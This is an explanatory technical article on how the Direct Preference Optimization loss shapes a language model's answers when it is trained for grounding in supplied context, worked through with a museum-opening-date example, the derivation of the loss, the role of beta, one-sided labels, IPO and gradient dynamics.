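# Direct Preference Optimization for grounding: how the loss changes what a model answers

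## What do grounding and preference training mean?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same input, where a person or another model has marked one response as better. It dates from 2023 and began as a general way to fit chat assistants to what people like. Researchers have since applied it to the narrower goal of grounding, which means basing an answer on material supplied with the question, called the context, such as a document or an image.

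Suppose a museum visitor gives a model a guidebook page containing the sentence "The museum opened in 1987" and asks when the museum opened. Without the page, the model would answer 1985, the date in its training data. Such conflicts can arise wherever a model works from documents, and *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) lists summarisation and question answering among the affected tasks.

Whether 1987 is the right answer depends on what one wants. Grounding concerns where the answer comes from, which here should be the page. Faithfulness means that the context supports every claim in the finished answer. Factuality means that the answer agrees with the facts of the world, whatever context came with the question. Helpfulness is how well the answer serves the person who asked. Most good answers have all four properties, which is why people confuse them.

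Faithfulness and truth can differ. If the guidebook has a misprint and the museum really opened in 1985, then "1987" is faithful but false, while "1985" is true but unfaithful. Grounding also differs from factuality here, because a model that relies on the page gets the year wrong and one that doesn't use it gets the year right. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for unsupported statements, gives a more extreme example. A document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, the user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris, which is true but unfaithful.

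Grounding and faithfulness are harder to separate. Suppose the page had given 1985, the same year as the model's memory. A model that ignored the page would still answer 1985, and the answer would be faithful because the page supports it. The lack of grounding would show only if the page gave a different year. An answer can also contain a grounded date and still be unfaithful as a whole, as when a model takes 1987 from the page and then adds that the museum occupies a former railway depot, which the page doesn't mention.

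An answer can be true and fully supported by its source and still be unhelpful. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, a test of answers drawn from long documents, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell. The model replies, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The financial report fully supports this reply, but the reply doesn't tell the user what the reasons were. "The museum opened in the twentieth century" would be true and unhelpful in the same way. If the visitor asks who designed the building and the page names no architect, the grounded reply is that the page does not give one, though a correct name from memory would help the visitor more.

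So the museum question has no single correct answer until someone decides which source takes priority. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) calls this decision a conflict policy. In its example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation might count that reply as an error, while a researcher on general question answering might not. In the benchmark of Jacovi and colleagues, the model must keep outside knowledge out of its answer even where it conflicts with the document. The current version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), uses the same prompts with newer judge models. Giving the document priority suits a lawyer who wants a contract summarised. It is less clear that the museum visitor wants this, and Bang and colleagues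 accept that the choice depends on the application.

According to Liu and colleagues, the word "hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text, and later came to mean any fluent falsehood. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates factuality hallucinations from faithfulness hallucinations but acknowledges that the field's categories still overlap. It is simplest to keep the word for a statement that neither the context nor the facts support. By that definition, 1991 would be a hallucination, 1985 is unfaithful but true, and 1987, because of the misprint, is faithful but false. "Faithfulness" also has more than one meaning. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) points out that some researchers use it for whether a model's written reasoning accurately represents the process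 inside the model. This faithfulness of stated reasoning is separate from whether a document supports the answer.

### The probability of a response

To see what training does to the museum answer, one has to know what a model assigns to it. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next, given the input and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

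$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where *x* is the input, including any context, *y* is a response of *T* tokens, and *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> stands for the tokens before position *t*.

Suppose the response "It opened in 1987." is five tokens, counting the full stop, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 with the guidebook page in the input. The probability of the whole response is the product, about 0.097. If the model gives 1985 a probability of 0.6 in the fourth position and everything else stays the same, "It opened in 1985." has a probability of about 0.194, twice as much. So even with the page in its input, the model is more likely to give the date from its memory than the date on the page.

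The product of many small probabilities quickly becomes too small to work with easily, so researchers add their logarithms instead. For the 1987 response, the natural logarithms are −0.69, −0.22, −0.11, −1.20 and −0.11, which total −2.33. The 1985 response totals −1.64. The entire difference of 0.69 comes from the year token. Longer responses usually have lower totals because each additional token adds a term that is zero or negative.

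A model's response distribution gives the probability of every response it could write to one input. These probabilities sum to one, so if one response becomes more probable, others must become less probable. One way to look for grounding is to compare a response's probability with and without the page in the input. If "It opened in 1987." is just as probable without the page, the page has had no effect on that answer.

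The most direct way to change the distribution is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect inputs with good responses and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes SFT as a per-token update in which the model learns to predict each next token of the given response. Fine-tuning on the 1987 answer raises the probability of 1987 after "It opened in". This lowers the combined probability of the other tokens in that position, but the method doesn't single out 1985 as the one to lower. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, criticize SFT in general because it reinforces good examples but has no direct way to make fluent, wrong answers less likely.

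### From preference pairs to DPO

A preference pair consists of an input, a preferred response and a dispreferred one. Pairs are easier to obtain than exemplary answers, because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

Before DPO, the standard use of such pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It begins with SFT, which teaches the model to answer questions. The fine-tuned model then generates pairs of answers, and people choose the one they prefer in each pair. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which takes an input and a response and returns a single score. Training pushes the score of the preferred response above that of the other, and a wider gap means a higher predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response. In the last stage, the language model, which researchers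 call the policy, generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable.

A policy that chases the score without restraint runs into trouble. The reward model learned from one range of responses, and its scores mean little outside that range. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, give this as a reason for holding the policy near its starting point. They add that the restraint keeps the model's answers varied, where it might otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring ones. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model:

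$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the log-probability under the policy minus the log-probability under the reference model. For example, if only two answers are possible, the reference model might give 1985 a probability of two thirds and 1987 a probability of one third. If training raises the probability of 1987 to nine tenths, the divergence is about 0.70. It is never negative, and it would be zero if training had changed nothing. Swapping the two models gives 0.93, so the divergence is not a true distance. Because the average is over the policy's own responses, the penalty is large when the policy often writes something the reference model would hardly ever write. A setting called beta controls how much the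 penalty counts, and a smaller beta lets the policy move further from the reference model.

RLHF requires developers to train several models and to keep generating text throughout the last stage, and the reinforcement learning can be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can pursue the same goal, high reward at a limited KL divergence, by training on the pairs directly. Their loss is computed from the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the two responses, and training requires no separate reward model or newly generated text. Beta remains a setting in the loss.

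Developers took a few months to adopt DPO. Lambert recalls that no clearly influential model used it until the autumn of 2023, after developers had found that it needs unusually small training steps. Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, two openly released chat models, then made it popular, and Meta used it for Llama 3 Instruct. In the November 2026 edition of the book, Lambert judges that reinforcement learning gives slightly better quality, but he still recommends that most practitioners start with DPO or its relatives, because they are simple and the data usually matter more than the algorithm.

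### What a preference label rewards

If the data matter most, then what the labels express matters for grounding. A label records which response won, but usually not why. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) remark that even the people who made the choice may not know the reason. The preferred response also only has to beat the other one, and as Lambert notes, both may be wrong.

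Whether a claim is supported probably has little effect on general-purpose preference labels. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark specific errors in model outputs and another group to rate the same outputs overall. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source text lowered it much less. Checking a fact takes effort, and annotators under time pressure look for shortcuts, such as judging by tone. When the researchers prompted models to write assertively, crowdworkers overlooked more of the errors. Those were 2023 models, and their successors write more smoothly, which seems unlikely to have made unsupported claims easier to spot. The finding on refusals is a problem for grounding because "The page does not name an architect" is sometimes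 the only faithful answer, and an annotator in a hurry could well take it for a refusal.

Chaduvula and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical example about the capital of Australia. An annotator may prefer a confident sentence that names Sydney and praises the city over the single word "Canberra". Training on such a pair pushes the model towards the false answer unless someone corrects the label first.

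Citations show readers where a claim comes from, but readers differ in how much they care whether a citation supports the claim. In *Search Arena* (2025), a study of how users compare models that search the web, people favoured answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones. In *SciArena* (2025), researchers comparing answers about the scientific literature preferred citations that were relevant to the claim. Hou and colleagues reanalysed the SciArena votes, controlling for the length and content of the answers. They found that the experts, who had access to the cited sources, tended to prefer fewer citations from a wider range of works. In a second, much smaller set of expert judgements, mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list counted against an answer.

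Labels from experts who have the sources are therefore much better than casual ones, but most DPO training does not use expert labels. According to Lambert, strong language models label most of the popular datasets. Hou and colleagues tested four such judges on the SciArena pairs without giving them the cited sources. All four favoured a wide range of citations more strongly than the experts did, although none could check whether any citation supported its claim.

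Even a careful labeller with access to every source needs to know which property to reward. Suppose the context is the misprinted guidebook page and the two responses are "It opened in 1987." and "It opened in 1985." A labeller judging faithfulness to the page would prefer 1987, while one judging factuality against a reliable history of the museum would prefer 1985. One judging general helpfulness might choose either, or be swayed by a friendly line about the collection. DPO would train equally well on any of these labels, because the loss includes which response was preferred but not why. Training a model to follow the page therefore requires pairs made for that purpose. The page has to be part of the input, and the dispreferred response should be as fluent and confident as the preferred one, so that support from the page is the main difference between them.

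## How does DPO turn preference pairs into a loss?

DPO has the same goal as RLHF, and when the reward is known, a formula gives the policy that best meets that goal. Rafailov and colleagues solved this formula for the reward, so that every policy corresponds to a reward. They then fitted that reward to the preference pairs.

In this worked example, the model has four possible answers to the museum question. With the guidebook page in the input, the reference model assigns a probability of 0.20 to the faithful answer, 1987; 0.50 to the answer from memory, 1985; 0.10 to "The document does not say"; and 0.20 to all other years together.

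### The best policy for a known reward

For one input *x*, the goal of RLHF is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward of response *y*. The divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, so both terms fit inside one average. Dividing by minus beta then turns the maximum into a minimum:

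$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right]$$

The next step combines the reference probabilities and the rewards into one new distribution. Each response's reference probability is multiplied by the exponential of its reward over beta, and the results are divided by their total so that they sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

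The total, *Z*(*x*), is the partition function. The quantity to minimise can then be written as the KL divergence between π and π\*, minus log *Z*(*x*). Since *Z*(*x*) does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, the best policy is π\*.

Suppose 1987 has a reward of ln 9, about 2.2, the other three answers have a reward of zero, and beta is 1. The exponential of ln 9 is 9, so 1987 gets a weight of 0.20 × 9 = 1.8, while the others keep 0.50, 0.10 and 0.20. The weights total 2.6, so the probability of 1987 is 1.8 / 2.6 = 0.69. The RLHF objective is then 0.96. An unchanged model would score 0.44, and a model that always answered 1987 would score 0.59, because the divergence penalty would cancel most of the reward.

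The total is easy to compute for four answers, but a real model can write far more. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> responses of just five tokens. Summing over them all is infeasible, so the formula alone doesn't replace reinforcement learning.

### From the reward to the loss

Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

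If the policy being trained replaces π\*, the first term on the right is the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that training has made more probable and negative for those it has made less probable. The second term still contains the partition function, but it is the same for every response to a given input.

This matters because a preference depends only on a difference between two rewards. Rafailov and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the probability that a rater prefers response *y*<sub>w</sub> over response *y*<sub>l</sub> is

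$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a reward difference of ln 9 gives 90%. When we substitute the expression for the reward, β log *Z*(*x*) cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. It also cancels for rankings of several responses, and *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) relies on this to train on rankings that leave some positions open.

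What remains is to choose the policy under which the recorded preferences are most probable. This means minimising the average negative logarithm of their probabilities, which is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

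Here *r̂* is the implicit reward, π<sub>θ</sub> is the policy with adjustable parameters θ, *y*<sub>w</sub> is the preferred response and *y*<sub>l</sub> is the dispreferred one. The difference *m* between the two implicit rewards is the margin. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. Suppose training on the pair "1987 over 1985" doubles the probability of 1987 to 0.40 and halves that of 1985 to 0.25. With beta at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.069 and −0.069, the margin is 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626.

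### What beta does at the optimum

If raters prefer 1987 to 1985 in 90% of comparisons, the reward difference is ln 9, and the optimal policy multiplies the odds of 1987 against 1985 by 9 to the power 1/beta. The reference model gives 1987 a probability of 0.20 and 1985 a probability of 0.50, so the odds start at 0.4. With beta at 1, the odds rise ninefold to 3.6. With beta at 0.1, the factor is 9<sup>10</sup>, about 3.5 billion.

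If raters also prefer 1987 to each of the other two answers 90% of the time, and are evenly split between any two of the remaining three, the whole optimum follows:

| Answer | Reference model | Optimum, beta 1 | Optimum, beta 0.5 | Optimum, beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 0.20 | 0.692 | 0.953 | almost 1 |
| 1985 | 0.50 | 0.192 | 0.029 | below 10<sup>−9</sup> |
| "The document does not say" | 0.10 | 0.038 | 0.006 | below 10<sup>−9</sup> |
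| Any other year | 0.20 | 0.077 | 0.012 | below 10<sup>−9</sup> |

The three answers with equal rewards keep their proportions to each other, whatever beta is. Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. At 0.1, a 90% preference among raters becomes near certainty in the optimal model, rather than staying at 90%.

### What the equivalence guarantees

Rafailov and colleagues proved that computing the reward from the policy, instead of choosing it freely, doesn't rule out any rewards. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to an input changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy, so rewards that differ only in this way are interchangeable. Among the interchangeable versions of a reward, exactly one equals beta times the log-ratio of some policy to the reference model. The proof assumes that beta is positive and the reference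 model gives every response a probability above zero.

The best policy under the DPO loss is the one RLHF would reach if it fitted the reward model perfectly to the same preferences and then optimised perfectly against it. Real raters may not follow the Bradley–Terry model, and their preferences can even be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and RLHF still have the same optimum in such cases, as long as the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward is finite.

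DPO and PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, share an optimum, but their training runs can end in different places. In the original 2023 experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 on a small task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 training runs with several methods, DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward.

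The proof also assumes that the policy is a table in which the probability of every response to every input can be set separately. No real model meets this assumption, because a neural network has far fewer parameters than such a table has entries, so changing one probability changes others. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) constructed a small example in which this makes the policy worse. Three responses have true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter. Raising the parameter makes the middle response more probable and the best one less probable. If most comparisons in the data are between the middle response and the worst, DPO raises the parameter to fit them, and the average reward drops below that of the untrained policy.

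This happens even with unlimited data from raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. RLHF avoids it because a separate reward model can learn all three rewards before the policy changes. A one-parameter policy is an extreme case, so it can't show how often large models fail this way. But Gopalan and colleagues also corrected the loss for this problem, and on real language models the corrected version matched held-out human preferences better than plain DPO did. The problem therefore probably has some practical effect.

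### Labels that never disagree

The requirement of a finite reward causes more trouble for grounding. The optimum in the table exists because one rater in ten disagreed. Pairs built for faithfulness usually have no such disagreement, because a developer writes one response that the page supports and one that it contradicts, and always marks the supported one as preferred.

With such one-sided labels, the loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin grows. It is 0.049 at a margin of 3 and 0.0025 at a margin of 6, and it approaches zero without ever reaching it, so no finite margin minimizes it. With a 90% preference, the average loss is lowest at a margin of ln 9. Beyond that, it rises because the increase in loss from the 10% of labels that disagree outweighs the decrease from the other 90%.

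Raising beta can't fix this. With beta at 5, which is a very strong restraint, a 90% preference multiplies the odds by only 1.6 at the optimum, a 99% preference by 2.5, and a 99.9% preference by 4.0. If the preference is unanimous, there is no limit. Azar and colleagues describe this as a KL restraint that weakens as preferences become more one-sided. Ordinary preference data has the same problem because most pairs have only one or a few labels. If 80% of all raters would prefer a response, three raters chosen at random will all prefer it about half the time, making the data look unanimous.

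RLHF has the same problem in principle, because a reward model that fitted unanimous labels perfectly would need infinite rewards. In practice, as Azar and colleagues point out, developers regularise the reward model so that its scores stay moderate, and the KL penalty can then keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) restores it by training a reward model and fitting the policy's implicit rewards to that model's scores. This performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and better on biased data.

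Azar and colleagues instead changed the goal. They traced the problem to the fact that RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds of being preferred, which have no upper limit. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% preference adds 2.3 to the log-odds, slightly more than going from 50% to 90%. Their method, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximises the probability of being preferred, which can't exceed one, minus a KL penalty with a weight τ that plays the part of beta. The loss is

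$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The IPO loss is zero when the log-odds between the two responses have risen by 1/(2τ), and it increases equally for an overshoot or a shortfall of the same size. With τ at 0.1, reaching the target multiplies the odds of 1987 against 1985 by *e*<sup>5</sup>, about 148, which brings them to 59. In a toy experiment with three answers, one of which beat both others in the data, Azar and colleagues found that DPO moved all the probability to the winner at every setting, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when τ was large.

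A fixed target can also be too small to reverse the model's preference. In the museum case, with τ at 1, IPO multiplies the odds by only 1.65, from 0.4 to 0.66, so the model still favours 1985. Reversing the order requires τ below about 0.55. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes more generally that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still rank the dispreferred response higher, if the reference model favoured it strongly enough.

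A simpler remedy is to keep the DPO loss but treat each label as if it had a small chance of being wrong. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) relates this remedy to IPO. A 10% chance of error puts the minimum back at a margin of ln 9, as if one rater in ten had disagreed. But a finite minimum can still be very far from the reference model. At a beta of 0.1, a margin of ln 9 again corresponds to a 3.5-billion-fold change in the odds.

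### What one pair leaves open

A developer may be glad to see 1985 disappear, since the page contradicts it. The question is which answer takes its place. Consider two policies that training on the pair "1987 over 1985" might produce:

| Answer | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| 1985 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| "The document does not say" | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
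| Any other year | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.80 |

Policy A behaves as the developer wanted. Four times out of five, policy B gives a year that is neither on the page nor in the model's memory, and it gives the faithful answer less often than the untrained model did. But the odds of 1987 against 1985 are 9 to 1 under both policies, so both have the same margin, which is 0.31 at a beta of 0.1. Both therefore have the same loss, 0.55, down from 0.693.

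RLHF would distinguish policy A from policy B. With the earlier rewards and a beta of 1, its objective is 0.89 for policy A, −0.80 for policy B and 0.44 for the untrained model. That objective averages over everything the policy writes, including the other years, whereas the DPO loss contains only the two responses in the pair. Multiplying both responses' probabilities by the same factor leaves the DPO loss unchanged, which Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. Asadi and colleagues describe it as one constraint for two unknown probabilities. At odds of 9, the two probabilities can be no higher than 0.9 and 0.1, but they can be arbitrarily close to zero.

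IPO has the same weakness because its loss depends on the same ratio, so the loss is also equal for the two policies. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO keeps the ratio between the paired responses' probabilities near its starting value but does not keep each response's own probability near where it started.

One-sided labels make the freedom even larger. Fisch and colleagues analysed a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair, with a policy flexible enough to set each probability separately. The loss then approaches its lowest value whenever the dispreferred responses fall towards zero probability while the preferred ones stay above zero. A model could reach a near-minimal loss even if it gave the preferred answer, 1987, once in a thousand times and a year other than the dispreferred one the rest of the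 time. Fisch and colleagues argue that these assumptions are closer to practice than they look, because most datasets have only one or a few labels per pair and the models have billions of parameters. Their result describes what the loss permits, but where a model ends up also depends on the training steps, and preferred responses do sometimes lose probability during training.

### Covering more of the responses

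More comparisons narrow the range of policies that fit the data equally well. If the developer adds the pair "1987 over another year", its loss at a beta of 0.1 is 0.61 under policy A. Under policy B it is 0.81, which is worse than the 0.693 before training, so policy B no longer fits as well as policy A. Four probabilities that sum to one can vary in three independent ways, and one pair fixes only one of them. Comparing 1987 with each of the other three answers fixes all three.

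*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that the DPO loss has only one optimal policy if every response has some chance of being compared with every other. For the museum question, where 90% of preferences favor 1987, that is the policy in the earlier table. An answer that never appears in the data breaks this condition. Azar and colleagues show, in an example with three responses, that leaving one out is enough to give the IPO loss infinitely many optimal policies.

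With one-sided labels, the loss still has no finite optimum even when the pairs cover every alternative, but full coverage pushes the model in a better direction. If 1987 is preferred to all three alternatives, minimizing the loss drives the probability of each alternative toward zero relative to 1987, so the probability of 1987 approaches one. With the single pair, only 1985 has to become this rare relative to 1987.

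Coverage also depends on where the responses come from. Rafailov and colleagues have the reference model write both responses in each pair. For the museum question, 36% of pairs drawn this way would include a year other than 1987 or 1985, which a hand-built pair of those two years never does. For the film reviews, they drew four continuations of each opening and compared all six possible pairs, which may partly explain why DPO did so well there.

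Even a unique optimum can depend on how the responses are sampled. Chen and colleagues proved that the optimal policy is the same for every way of sampling only if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose 90% of raters prefer 1987 to 1985, and 90% prefer 1985 to "The document does not say". The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that nearly 99% prefer 1987 to "The document does not say". If the real figure is 60%, because many raters like a cautious answer, no set of rewards fits all three comparisons. The optimum is then a compromise that gives more weight to the comparisons that occur more often, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't change this weighting.

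The effect can build up when developers train in rounds and use each new model to write the next pairs. Chen and colleagues simulated such rounds with preferences derived from human ratings of four responses per prompt. When the preferences formed a consistent order, drawing more heavily on the current model or updating more aggressively concentrated nearly all the probability on one response. The same choices could make the policy swing back and forth without settling when the preferences were circular. Chen and colleagues calculated these results on four-response distributions and did not train a language model, but the results suggest that developers should continue to include some responses from a fixed source.

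No dataset can cover everything a language model might write. "Any other year" stands for hundreds of answers, and a pair that includes 1991 places no direct constraint on 1992. Guo and colleagues therefore changed the loss instead of the data. They showed that the full DPO loss, averaged over all possible pairs, splits into a part that depends on the labels and a part that only holds the policy near the reference model. The second part needs no labels, so it can cover responses that nobody has compared. At the optimum, if one exists, the probabilities of all uncompared responses change by the same factor, while those of preferred responses change by a larger factor and those of dispreferred responses by a smaller one.

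That would exclude policy B, in which other years become four times as probable and 1987 becomes less than half as probable. To make the calculation feasible, Guo and colleagues treat all the uncompared responses as a single response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the compared responses. For the pair of 1987 and 1985, this probability is 0.30 under the reference model, and the modified loss penalises a policy that raises it to 0.90.

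## What does a training step do to each response?

Policy A usually gives the faithful answer and policy B rarely does, but both have the same DPO loss. Which kind of policy a model ends up with therefore depends on the training steps. Each step computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in the model's parameters that raises the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction.

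For one pair with margin *m*, the loss is −log σ(*m*), and its slope with respect to the margin is −σ(−*m*). The margin is beta times a difference of log-ratios, and the reference model's terms in it are constants, so they drop out of the gradient. Rafailov and colleagues arrive at

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

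A step against this gradient pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the dispreferred response down. Both pushes have weight βσ(−*m*). (The main text of the original paper gives the correct sign inside σ, but the appendix reverses it, which would make the weight grow with the margin.) The reference model affects only the weight, so for a single pair it changes the size of the step but not its direction.

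### How the weight fades

With beta at 0.1, the weight starts at 0.05, because the margin is zero and σ(0) is one half. It falls to 0.01 when the margin reaches ln 9, about 2.2. To reach that margin, the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities must change by about 22 nats, where one nat is a factor of *e* in their probability ratio. Beyond that point the weight shrinks almost exponentially, to 0.00025 at a margin of 6.

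Wang (2026), in *Group Orthogonalized Policy Optimization*, calls this saturation and considers it a defect because learning can stall once a policy becomes confident. When labels are unanimous, there is no finite optimum, and saturation is more of a brake that keeps slowing the margin's growth. If each step moves the margin in proportion to the weight, going from 3 to 4 takes about 2.6 times as many steps as going from 2 to 3. When one label in ten disagrees, the opposing pushes balance at the optimal margin of ln 9, where each dissenting label has nine times the weight of a majority label.

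A larger beta makes the push stronger at first, but the push fades sooner. At the start, the weight is 0.25 for a beta of 0.5 and 0.05 for a beta of 0.1. When the margin reaches 5 nats, both weights are about 0.038. At 10 nats, the weight is 0.003 for the larger beta and 0.027 for the smaller. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) describes a strong beta as dragging the policy back towards the reference model. On a single pair with a positive margin, though, a strong beta only weakens the push, which still moves the policy away from the reference model.

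Rafailov and colleagues say the weight is larger when the implicit reward ranks the two responses wrongly. But the implicit reward measures change since the start of training, so every pair starts with a margin of zero, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a hundred to one gets the same initial weight as a pair it ranks backwards. *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concludes from experiments that the weighting mainly limits overfitting to pairs the model has already learned and gives little information about which preferences matter.

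### Four answers as a table of logits

A logit is a raw score that a model gives to a possible output. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Suppose the four answers to the museum question each had a logit that training could change independently. Raising the log-probability of 1987 would then raise its own logit in proportion to one minus its probability, and lower every other logit in proportion to that answer's probability. The downward push on 1985 does the reverse. At the starting probabilities, the changes in the logits, before multiplying by the weight and the step size, are:

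| Push | 1987 | 1985 | "The document does not say" | Any other year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward, on 1987 | +0.8 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Downward, on 1985 | +0.2 | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Both together | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Each push alone changes all four logits, but the effects on the two answers outside the pair cancel. Training on this pair therefore raises one logit and lowers another by the same amount:

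| Change in the two logits | 1987 | 1985 | "The document does not say" | Any other year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.353 | 0.325 | 0.107 | 0.214 |
| 1 | 0.529 | 0.179 | 0.097 | 0.195 |
| 2 | 0.801 | 0.037 | 0.054 | 0.108 |

The answers outside the pair become slightly more probable at first, because 1985 starts out so probable that it loses more probability than 1987 gains. Later they become less probable. With beta at 0.1, the weight is still 0.040 in the last row, so the model's behaviour changes long before saturation slows the training. By the time the weight reaches 0.01, only about one answer in 40,000 would be something other than 1987.

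In such a table the preferred response always gains. Let *s* be the total change in each of the two logits, which is positive because the weight is, and let *R* be the combined starting probability of all other answers. The new probability of the preferred response is

$$\pi'_w = \frac{\pi_w e^{s}}{\pi_w e^{s} + \pi_l e^{-s} + R} = \frac{\pi_w}{\pi_w + \pi_l e^{-2s} + R e^{-s}}$$

Before training, the three terms in the denominator on the right add up to one. After the step, both exponentials are below one, so the denominator is smaller and the preferred response's probability is larger. The same argument shows that the dispreferred response always loses probability. Every other answer keeps its logit and is divided by the same new total, so the ratio between any two of them never changes. For example, "Any other year" stays twice as probable as "The document does not say".

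Policy B is therefore unreachable, because it gives 1987 less than half its starting probability and makes other years eight times as probable as "The document does not say". If a real model ends up like policy B after training on this pair, the cause must be something the table leaves out.

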